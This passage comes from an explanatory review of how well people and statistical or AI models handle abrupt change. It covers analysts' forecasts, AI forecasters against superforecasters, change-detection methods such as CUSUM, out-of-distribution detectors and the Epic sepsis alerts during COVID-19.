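*Soft information* is knowledge that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the model's data, such as a manager's tone of voice or what an analyst sees on a factory visit. Bias is a systematic lean towards optimism or pessimism, and noise is the remaining scatter. Ye separated the three using how much analysts agreed with each other and how their forecasts related to the outcome. If several analysts depart from the model's forecast in the same direction and the company's earnings do too, the analysts probably share real information. If only one departs and earnings don't follow, the departure is more likely to be noise.

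Ye found that analysts beat the models at the start of a shock, when their soft information is most valuable. As the shock continues, bias and noise in the analysts' forecasts grow and their advantage shrinks, and sometimes the models take the lead. Early in the pandemic, for example, analysts expected a quick recovery and were more accurate than the models. As the crisis continued, they became too pessimistic and the models became more accurate.

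This is the clearest statement of a pattern that would be very important for oversight, because it implies that people should have more influence at first and less after some months. But the evidence is thin. The work is a preliminary draft that shows the result mainly in charts of selected crises and does not state how large the advantage was or how long it lasted. Its main conclusion is that soft information matters most at the onset, but its statistical model treats the amount of this information as constant over time, which Ye lists as a limitation. Ye also identified the shocks in retrospect, which analysts at the time could not do.

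In a later paper on the same markets, *Does Better Information Favor Humans or Machines?* (2025), Ye matched each analyst's forecast with a model forecast for the same company on the same day. The July draft had found the human advantage especially evident in emerging markets, where public data are scarce. The November paper instead finds that people do better relative to models in countries with rich and reliable data, and its abstract no longer mentions people's early advantage in shocks. Both people and models have become more accurate since 1985, but models have improved faster and narrowed the gap.

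The later paper gives better evidence that the analysts' advantage comes from soft information. In 2018, a European reform called MiFID II required fund managers to pay for research separately, which sharply reduced analysts' pay and the number of companies they covered. Their advantage over the models then shrank, presumably because analysts with less time and money to talk to companies gather less information that the models don't have.

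Breaks can also affect a single company. In the 2021 version of *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues trained an AI analyst on company reports, industry trends and economic data to predict share prices. It beat 53.7% of analysts' price targets between 2001 and 2016. People did better when a company was in financial distress or had many intangible assets, such as patents and brands. A company close to bankruptcy may survive because a bank agrees to wait, and its past accounts won't show whether the bank will agree. Combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI's also greatly reduced extreme errors, which fits how the COVID-19 crowd achieved its good scores.

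Companies in distress, like new car parts, appear all the time, so an overseer can plan for them and identify them by signs such as a falling share price or a missed payment. The result supports human review of a recognisable type of case more than it supports extra review during general upheaval.

### Judging the size of the change

People often get the direction of a change right and the size wrong. McNees obtained rare evidence on this from four economic forecasters, who gave him both their published forecasts and the raw output of their models. There were 841 pairs for the quarter ahead, and the published forecast was the more accurate in 62% of them. McNees then divided each adjustment by the model's error, the same ratio that the evidence on sales forecasts called β:

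| Adjustment divided by the model's error | Share of forecasts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 26% | Wrong direction, so accuracy falls |
| 0 to 1 | 46% | Right direction but too small, so accuracy improves |
| 1 to 2 | 17% | Somewhat too large, but accuracy still improves |
| Above 2 | 11% | So much too large that accuracy falls |

McNees concluded that forecasters usually adjusted too much, because a smaller adjustment would have been better in slightly more than half of the cases. Those cases include every adjustment in the wrong direction. Among adjustments in the right direction, more were too small than too large. Still, when McNees calculated the best fixed weight for each forecaster's adjustments to each variable, most weights were below 1, so the forecasters would generally have done better with smaller adjustments.

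The adjustments helped most where forecasters had fresher data than their models. They improved 90% of forecasts of short-term interest rates, which forecasters could look up daily while the models used quarterly figures. They improved only 36% of forecasts of imports, for which there was no reliable current data. For output as a whole the figure was 55%, not much better than chance. Part of the value of judgment therefore came from a gap in the models' data that more frequent updates could close.

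McNees's pairs cover about three years in the late 1980s, when the American economy was growing steadily, so they show adjustment in ordinary conditions. In the recessions that An and colleagues studied, forecasters typically made the opposite mistake, adjusting in the right direction but far too little. They lowered their growth forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases between April and October of the year before the recession, but the October forecasts were still almost five percentage points too high on average.

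Bianchi and colleagues found that forecasters of every type gave too much weight to their own judgment and too little to public information. This helps explain both mistakes. A forecaster who trusts a hunch will change a sound model in a quiet quarter, and one who trusts an established view of the economy may hold on to it as bad figures arrive. But the second mistake may be harder to exploit than it looks. When Bianchi and colleagues limited their model to what was known at the time, forecasters' past revisions barely helped predict their errors.

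A forecaster who can't know the size of a change should give a wide range, but the COVID-19 crowd's ranges were too narrow. Two weeks ahead, its 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome only 55% of the time. Four weeks ahead, they contained it 38% of the time, and its 50% ranges contained it only 5% of the time. The crowd's ranges hardly widened as it forecast further ahead. The renewal model's central estimates were worse, but its ranges widened quickly and contained the outcome more often. A hospital that reserved beds for the top of the range would have run short more often with the crowd's forecast, even though that forecast was closer on average.

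The crowd also had trouble judging how many deaths to expect. Suppose 2% of people with reported cases die, about three weeks after the report. Then 100,000 cases this week imply about 2,000 deaths in three weeks. A formula applies the delay and the proportion the same way every week, while people seem to have little intuition for them. Bosse and colleagues therefore propose that people predict how fast the epidemic will grow or shrink, and that a model convert their predictions into numbers of cases, hospital patients and deaths.

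### AI forecasters in 2026

Almost all the models in these comparisons are statistical. AI systems built on language models can also read the news, and several groups now test them against the best human forecasters.

The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, many of them about one-off events.

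The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier, because the institute has not collected superforecasters' predictions since then. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally forecast and update as a team. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems partly copy the market prices they can see.

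The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both problems by running live tournaments in which its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. A negative score means the ten best bots, as a team, did worse than ten professionals.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
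| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reported the latest score on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. On average, the best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people do, and the difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The top four forecasters are still human professionals, but the number of professionals in the top ten fell from nine in the spring to six in the summer.

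Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus reports separate scores for questions about abrupt change, so equal averages for people and AI could hide a large difference on those questions. If 5 questions in 100 concern a sudden break, and AI is better by 1 point on each of the other 95 while people are better by 19 points on each of the 5, the totals are equal. They would also be equal if the advantages were reversed. Metaculus split its spring results by question format, and the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on the others, but the groups were small and the split does not show whether bots or professionals forecast abrupt change better.

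There are some reasons to expect AI forecasters to be weaker at turning points. The standard instructions that Metaculus gives its own bots tell them to put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions and bad advice for the few in which the world changes fast. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, attributes much of AI's success to its capacity to work out historical base rates for nearly every part of a question, far faster than a person could. Base rates are least useful when the process that produced them has changed. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and until recently doubted that AI could compete with the best people.)

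Language models may also make the same errors as people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) gave several models a demand-forecasting task from an earlier experiment on people. Like people, the models reacted too much to news in stable series and too little in unstable ones, although their forecasts were on average closer than people's to the best possible ones. The economic forecasts showed the same pattern, with too much adjustment in quiet quarters and too little in recessions. PulseAugur's *More capable LLMs make worse forecasts on specific risk-heavy tasks* summarises another test, in which more capable models gave worse forecasts than less capable ones on series that grow ever faster and may suddenly change regime. Both tests used models well behind those of late 2026, and the second compares models only with one another, so it can't show that people would do better.

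The evidence that people forecast turning points better than models is mostly anecdotal. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures traders increasingly bet that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment reports that its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had given no such signal, and they were right. It argues that an AI system that relies on market prices would have followed the market. But the Federal Reserve didn't change course, so a forecaster who never reacts to anything would have done just as well in this case, though very badly in March 2020.

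A proper test would choose the questions in advance and compare human and AI forecasts on all of them. The questions could, for example, be those where a prediction market puts the chance of a sharp break from the recent past at 10% to 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could supply the human forecasts.

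## Noticing that conditions have changed

A forecaster who would cope well with a new situation still has to realise that it is new. Premise 3 of the common view is that people notice a change in time for it to matter. In March 2020 this was easy, because governments announced that they were closing their borders. Most changes come without an announcement, so an overseer has to infer them from figures that also move by chance.

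### Delay and false alarms

Suppose an airline's bookings fall 4% short of the forecast one month. This may be bad luck or the start of a lasting decline. A planner who cuts flights at once will sometimes do so unnecessarily, but one who waits three more months to learn more will have flown many empty seats if the decline is real. Every method of detecting change involves this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

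*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with simulated readings that vary around 0 until the 500th and around 0.1 afterwards. The random variation is ten times as large as the shift, so nobody could see the shift on a chart. A program kept a running score of the evidence for a change. With the alarm set at a score of 2, it detected the shift 60 readings after it happened. An alarm set at 1 would have responded sooner, but it would also have given a false alarm at reading 112.

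Statisticians have worked out how fast detection can be. If false alarms are rare, coming on average once in N readings, the shortest achievable average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(N) / D

where D measures how different the readings are after the change. For normally distributed readings whose average moves by s standard deviations, D is s²/2. With one false alarm per 1,000 readings, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 14 readings to detect, and a shift of half a standard deviation takes about 55. Small changes are therefore slow to detect for people and machines alike, if they see the same readings.

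### An experiment with coloured balls

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, used a simple task to test how well people make this trade-off. A computer draws balls from a bin of mostly red ones. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a bin of mostly blue ones. The participant sees only the balls drawn and has to judge whether the switch has happened.

Participants know the two numbers that describe each version of the task. The switching probability, q, is the chance of a switch before each draw. The reliability of the signal, d, is how many times more likely a blue ball is after the switch than before it. When d is 1.5, the bins hold 40% and 60% blue balls, so one ball is weak evidence of whether the switch has happened. When d is 9, they hold 10% and 90%.

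Suppose the first two balls are both blue. The table gives the probability of each of the three possible histories occurring together with two blue balls.

| History | d = 1.5, q = 0.05 | d = 9, q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1620 |
| Switch between the two balls | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.80 × 0.1 × 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.0144 |
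| No switch | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.1444 | 0.80 × 0.1 × 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.0064 |
| Probability of a switch, given two blue balls | 0.0294 / 0.1738 = 0.17 | 0.1764 / 0.1828 = 0.96 |

The same two balls should leave an observer fairly confident that nothing has changed in the noisy, stable version, and almost certain of a change in the other. (The example comes from Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*. They print 0.92 for the second version, which is the answer when q is 0.10.) For longer sequences, the observer can update the odds of a switch after each blue ball:

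new odds = d × (old odds + q) / (1 − q)

After a red ball, the observer divides by d instead of multiplying.

Someone who answers 0.60 in both versions overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second. Massey and Wu call this pattern *system neglect*. People respond mainly to the signals they see and give too little weight to how noisy those signals are and how often change occurs.

One of their three experiments shows this with matched sequences. When d is 1.5 and q is 0.05, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41% chance of a switch. When d is 4 and q is 0.15, the sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies almost exactly the same chance. Across many such matches, participants thought a switch was more likely after a sequence that looked striking but was weak evidence in its system than after one that looked dull but was strong evidence in its system.

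Another experiment comes closer to oversight, because participants had to make a choice rather than state a probability. Fifty students predicted the colour of the next ball, and Massey and Wu calculated the probability that a switch had already happened when each student first bet on blue. In the noisiest and most stable version, this probability averaged only 11%, so about nine in ten of these bets came before any switch. In the clearest and least stable version, it averaged 90%.

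Acting at a threshold as low as 11% would be right if missing a change cost about eight times as much as a false alarm, but here both mistakes cost nine cents. No single view of the costs could justify acting at 11% in one version and waiting for 90% in another.

System neglect predicts how people's reactions will differ between settings, but not whether they will overreact or underreact overall. When participants stated probabilities, they adjusted them too little in 11 of the 12 versions. When they made predictions, they changed them 42% more often than an ideal observer would have. Like those predictions, an overseer's decision whether to override a model is a choice between two options, so there is some reason to expect overreaction there too.

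### Whether practice helps

The participants in these experiments got a different version of the task every few minutes, so they may not have had time to learn any of them. Li, Massey and Wu tested this by assigning 240 students to 12 versions, 20 to each, and keeping each student on the same version for 20 rounds of ten balls. After every round, the students learned whether the switch had happened and, if so, exactly when.

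The students earned $11.05 on average. An ideal observer would have earned $12.95, and someone who always answered 50% would have earned $8.00, so the students captured about 60% of what skill could add. They did not improve overall relative to the ideal observer. Although 55% of them did better over time, that share is not statistically distinguishable from half. System neglect was strongest in the first four rounds but still clear in the last four.

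Students did improve in some versions with highly reliable signals. Li, Massey and Wu explain this by the consistency of the feedback, meaning whether the way of reacting that would have worked best in one round also works well in others. In the version with d of 9 and q of 0.02, it usually does. In the version with d of 3 and q of 0.10, a student may learn from one round to react to the first blue ball, then do badly by reacting that way in the next. Students learned more when the feedback was more consistent.

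Overseers usually learn in worse circumstances than these students did. A hospital that retrains its staff to distrust a model may never find out whether the model had got worse. Overseers get feedback on thousands of outputs but on very few changes in conditions, so Berger and colleagues' evidence that feedback helps people work with AI may apply much better to judging single outputs than to judging whether conditions have changed.

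### The same pattern in forecasts

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand forecasting behavior*, found system neglect in a task closer to ordinary work. Students forecast a product's demand, which moved because of temporary shocks and, in some versions, permanent ones. A good forecaster corrects each forecast by a share α of the latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (latest demand − old forecast)

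The best α depends on the ratio W between the variance of the permanent shocks and that of the temporary ones:

α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W))

With no permanent shocks, the best α is zero, so the forecaster should ignore every error. The students' α was 0.39. If demand came in 20 units above the forecast, they raised the next forecast by about 8 units when they should have left it unchanged. With permanent shocks four times as large as temporary ones, W is 16 and the best α is 0.94. The students' α was 0.70, so after the same error they raised the next forecast by 14 units when they should have raised it by about 19.

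This result held up when the experiment was repeated at two other universities with 274 students in all, as Katok and Hyndman (2023) describe in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*. The values were 0.37 and 0.29 in the stable version, and 0.79 at both universities in the unstable one. Kremer and colleagues also report that these errors reduce accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones. As mentioned earlier, language models show the same pattern in a task of this kind, so replacing the human monitor with an AI one may not remove it.

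*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2025) indicates the size of the effect. It repeated the coloured-ball task with 30 people in a brain scanner. When the switching probability rose tenfold, from 1% to 10%, participants reacted as if it had risen from about 4% to 6.5%. They treated a sixfold difference in the reliability of the signal as less than twofold. Sensitivity to reliability was associated with activity in one brain network and sensitivity to the switching probability with activity in another, and people who were good at allowing for one were not especially good at allowing for the other. Someone who judges well which readings to trust may therefore still misjudge how often conditions change. According to the journal's assessment, other habits could produce similar answers, such as shifting estimates towards the average of the values used in the experiment.

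Decisions also depend on people's attitude to risk, not only on their judgment. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* (Seifert, Ulu and Guha, 2023) studied prices in experimental insurance markets and found the pattern only when participants initially thought a shift was unlikely. When they initially thought one was likely, changes in their attitude to risk offset the pattern.

### What this means for overseers

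Most supervision of AI takes place in settings that resemble the noisy, stable version of the task, where people tend to see changes that haven't happened. A model in use for a year produces plenty of odd outputs, and very few of them mean that the world has changed. An overseer who wrongly suspects a change will start to override good outputs, which raises the rate h.

People react too little when change is frequent and the signs of it are clear. This is a problem for the common view, which depends on people reacting quickly in those conditions.

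The experiments don't test whether people keep paying attention, because participants looked at every ball and knew that a switch might come. Someone who has watched a reliable system for months may have stopped looking. So people can overreact to the signals they notice and still miss many others.

### Adding up small signs

A simple program can avoid much of this. The best-known method is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which engineers developed for factory quality control. It first expresses each reading as y, the number of standard deviations above its normal average. Then it updates a running total:

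new total = max(0, old total + y − k)

The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift to be detected, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit h (unrelated to the rate of spoiled outputs). While nothing has changed, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. After a lasting rise, the readings outweigh the allowance and the total climbs. A second total detects falls in the same way.

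The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh reading, the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. The example uses a k of 0.5 and a limit of 5.

| Reading | Value | y | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
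| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the change) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The highest value in the run, 60.7, came at reading 4, before the change. A person who responds to striking readings would have been most alarmed then, when everything was normal. That reading stopped affecting the CUSUM total within two steps, and the total responded instead to a series of moderately high readings.

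The method also weighs signals by their reliability, which people neglect. In the coloured-ball version, each blue ball adds the logarithm of d to the total and each red ball subtracts it. With a limit of 2, a single blue ball sets off the alarm when d is 9, but it takes five in a row when d is 1.5. The designer can set a higher limit where change is rare. Xie and colleagues review proofs that, for a given rate of false alarms, essentially no other method has a shorter worst-case delay, if the designer knows what the readings look like before and after the change.

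The next table compares CUSUM with the simpler practice of raising an alarm when any single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. It shows the average number of readings before an alarm.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Single-reading alarm | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| No shift (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

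CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly. With daily readings, it raises a false alarm on a single series about once every 15 months. But an organisation that monitors 200 independent series this way will get a false alarm every two or three days, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one.

These figures also suggest that the pandemic is a poor test of premise 3. A change that large would have set off almost any alarm as soon as the April passenger numbers arrived. CUSUM takes most of a year to detect a shift of only one standard deviation in a monthly series, and a person looking at the same numbers is unlikely to detect it sooner.

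### Detectors for unfamiliar cases

CUSUM needs a series of readings. Other programs, called *out-of-distribution detectors*, check one input at a time and estimate whether it is unlike the training data. They could in principle warn a hospital about the first strange scan instead of the fiftieth.

Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs work in one of two ways. Some measure how far an input's features, the numbers a neural network uses to represent it, are from those of the training data. Others measure how uncertain the model is about its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither method measures unfamiliarity. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat. It may also be very unsure about a blurry but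 ordinary cat.

Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A distance-based detector ranked a random dog picture as stranger than a random familiar one 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the classifier to learn the features that separate dogs from cats. In tests on larger models, even a program trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not fully separate them using the models' features, so a better measure of distance would not solve the problem. Larger models and more training data did not remove it either.

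*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors are often worse at catching things that look more out of place. The study tested 40 detection methods, some of them on a model that classifies skin lesions, which are reddish. Some photographs contained ink marks that the model had never seen in training. One common detector scored 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink, although black ink looks less like a lesion. The effect remained when the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs, so it doesn't come from other differences between the pictures. This seems to be partly because many distance measures give less weight to the directions in which ordinary pictures already vary a lot, and changes of colour lie mostly along those directions.

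The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting the passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. People, too, are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching. A dermatologist concentrating on a lesion might therefore overlook the same things as the detector, in which case adding the dermatologist would help less than one would hope. Anthony and colleagues did not test people, however.

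An overseer mostly wants to know whether the model's answers have become worse, and an input can be strange without affecting them. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compared how much a shift harmed predictions of patients' survival with how easily detectors spotted it, across 16 combinations of task and shift. Even for the detector designed for this purpose, the correlation was 0.26, and the rank correlation was only 0.05. Some obvious shifts were nearly harmless, while some very damaging ones were only moderately detectable. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), models that search software for security flaws lost far more reliability on a new software project than its distance from the training data suggested. Still, that distance provided useful information about reliability that the language models' stated confidence did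 not provide.

Choosing a good detector in advance is also hard. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), the best detector differed between kinds of image, and changing the underlying model changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 methods and found that their success depended on how the monitored model had been trained. Neither the model's accuracy nor its calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its record) reliably predicted this effect. An organisation therefore has to test detectors on its own model, using shifts it can think of beforehand.

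The trade-off between delay and false alarms also appears in satellite and aerial imagery. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared detectors that judge one image at a time with detectors that compare a whole batch against the training data. Batch detectors worked well once enough images had accumulated. Single-image detectors responded immediately but were less accurate.

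### Changes that nobody measures

None of these input detectors can pick up a concept shift that changes P(y | x) but leaves P(x) as it was, and better engineering cannot fix this. A detector calculates its score from the input x alone, so the scores have exactly the same distribution before and after the shift, and the detector goes off no more often than it did before. A person who sees only the model's inputs cannot detect such a shift either.

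The program can still detect such a change by applying CUSUM to the model's errors, but it has to wait for outcomes. People may have a third source of information in everything around them that nobody records. The table applies this to the electricity model described at the start and to a bank that predicts whether borrowers will repay.

| Change | Monitor on inputs | Monitor on errors | Person |
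|---|---|---|---|
| Hotter summers | Can detect it | Can detect it if errors grow | May notice it |
| Solar panels on many roofs | Nothing to detect | Can detect it once demand figures arrive | May notice the panels first |
| A fire at the largest factory | Nothing to detect | One large error, after the event | Knows as soon as someone calls |
| Borrowers become less reliable for no visible reason | Nothing to detect | Can detect it when loans go bad | No sign until then |

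People have the clearest advantage in the two middle rows. They can also notice side effects that no one thought to log. For example, nurses may notice that an alert goes off far too often. In the last row, neither the people nor the program can detect the change.

CUSUM can take years to detect a change. Suppose the bank learns how each month's loans turned out only after two years, and the share that go bad rises by one standard deviation of its usual monthly variation. CUSUM needs about ten months' worth of loans to detect this, so the bank would find out almost three years after the change began. A loan officer who hears in the first week that a large local employer is about to close could warn the bank much sooner. But the officer will also hear many rumours that come to nothing, and people in the experiments overreacted to weak signals like these when the setting was mostly stable.

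## Medical and public-service decision aids when the data shift

Nurses who get a wrong warning from a computer can ignore it and treat the patient correctly, or they can report that the warnings in general no longer make sense, so that the hospital repairs or withdraws the tool. In the best-known medical example from the pandemic, a hospital withdrew a whole tool, although people who defend human oversight usually have the correction of single cases in mind.

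### The sepsis alerts of April 2020

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Every 20 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more sets off an alert.

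Michigan paused these alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They applied Michigan's threshold to scores from four health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

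| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

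The rise in alerts doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Losing healthy patients can raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to 14%, while the number stayed at 953 a day. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from newly admitted or sicker patients, or from higher scores for patients much like the earlier ones. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the additional alerts may have been for people in danger.

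Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless call the alerts spurious. They blame a change in the patients (covariate shift) and a change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis (concept shift). One of them, Karandeep Singh, chaired the committee that stopped the alerts and also helped count them. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Singh more cautiously gives sicker patients as one reason for the rise and dataset shift as another possible reason.

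Michigan may have been right to pause the alerts even if they were accurate. Staff can respond to only so many alerts, and many hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection, whereas COVID-19 is viral. The nurses were well placed to judge whether the alerts were useful to them, but not whether the model's error rate had risen.

A simple program could have detected the rise in alerts sooner. In the eight weeks before the first case, the weekly share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. One week after the first case it was 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above its earlier average. An alarm on this share would have gone off one to two weeks before Michigan's pause. The same alarm on the number of alerts would have gone off only in the week of the pause, because falling patient numbers hid the rise. These figures pool 24 hospitals, and a single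 hospital's would vary more. Neither alarm would have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong.

### A failure without a change in conditions

The sepsis model had performed badly before the pandemic. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already flagged. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that the model also missed too many cases to be useful in two county emergency departments.

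*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how such a model could look good. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. It used the same ranking measure as Rahmani and colleagues' sepsis simulation, in which guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.87 when the study included every prediction up to discharge, but 0.62 for predictions from before patients met the definition of sepsis. For predictions from before staff had ordered any relevant test or treatment, when a warning would have been most useful, it scored 0.47, no better than guessing.

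Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the doctors. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the orders enter the patient's record, and the score rises. The doctor may then take the alert as independent confirmation, which is an extreme case of the double counting of shared evidence described earlier.

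Kamran and colleagues' data include most of 2020, so the pandemic may have contributed to their result, but it can't explain the cases missed in 2018 and 2019. The alerts stayed on through those two years and stopped only when their number jumped. One likely reason is that an unnecessary alert interrupts a nurse, while a missed case produces no alert to complain about. Doctors who recognise sepsis in time have little reason to check whether the program did too. Researchers found the problem by comparing scores with outcomes, which they could have done in any ordinary month.

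Epic released a new version in 2022, which each health system can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. On the same ranking measure, the new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one 0.65 to 0.84. However, the new version caught 60% of cases at a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

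### What clinicians should watch for

Finlayson and colleagues wrote their letter mainly as advice. They list changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour that can make a medical model unreliable. The table shows some of these changes, with details from their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*.

| Change | Example | What clinicians should report |
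|---|---|---|
| New equipment | A model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray | Changes in how staff collect data |
| New record software | A model predicting deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse after a change of software | Models that behave differently after an update |
| New treatment | Wider use of statins made predictions of heart disease inaccurate | Predictions that have become too high or too low |
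| New disease | Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu pandemic | Models that a recent event may have affected |
| New behaviour | After a celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms asked for tests | Trends they notice among their patients |

Front-line clinicians report what they notice, and a governance committee monitors accuracy and decides whether to retrain the model or switch it off. The committee should also make reporting easy and tell clinicians what came of their reports.

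This plan makes good use of what people know. A radiographer knows about a new scanner on the day it arrives, before any program has enough data to detect a shift. But some important changes look too trivial to report. The supplement cites research on hospital records in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result. Moving a ward's routine blood tests from the evening to the morning could make such a model less accurate, and few nurses would think to report the change.

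Finlayson and colleagues also ask clinicians to notice when a model's predictions disagree with their own judgment. This works only if clinicians form their own judgment, which they may not do after seeing the model's answer. The letter offers reasoned advice based on examples, but it doesn't test whether clinicians who follow the advice catch more failures.

### Correcting wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how clinicians respond to a faulty aid. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions, test results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant was meant to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably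 accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. With the biased models, the clinicians therefore got wrong at least 15% of the diagnoses they would have got right on their own.

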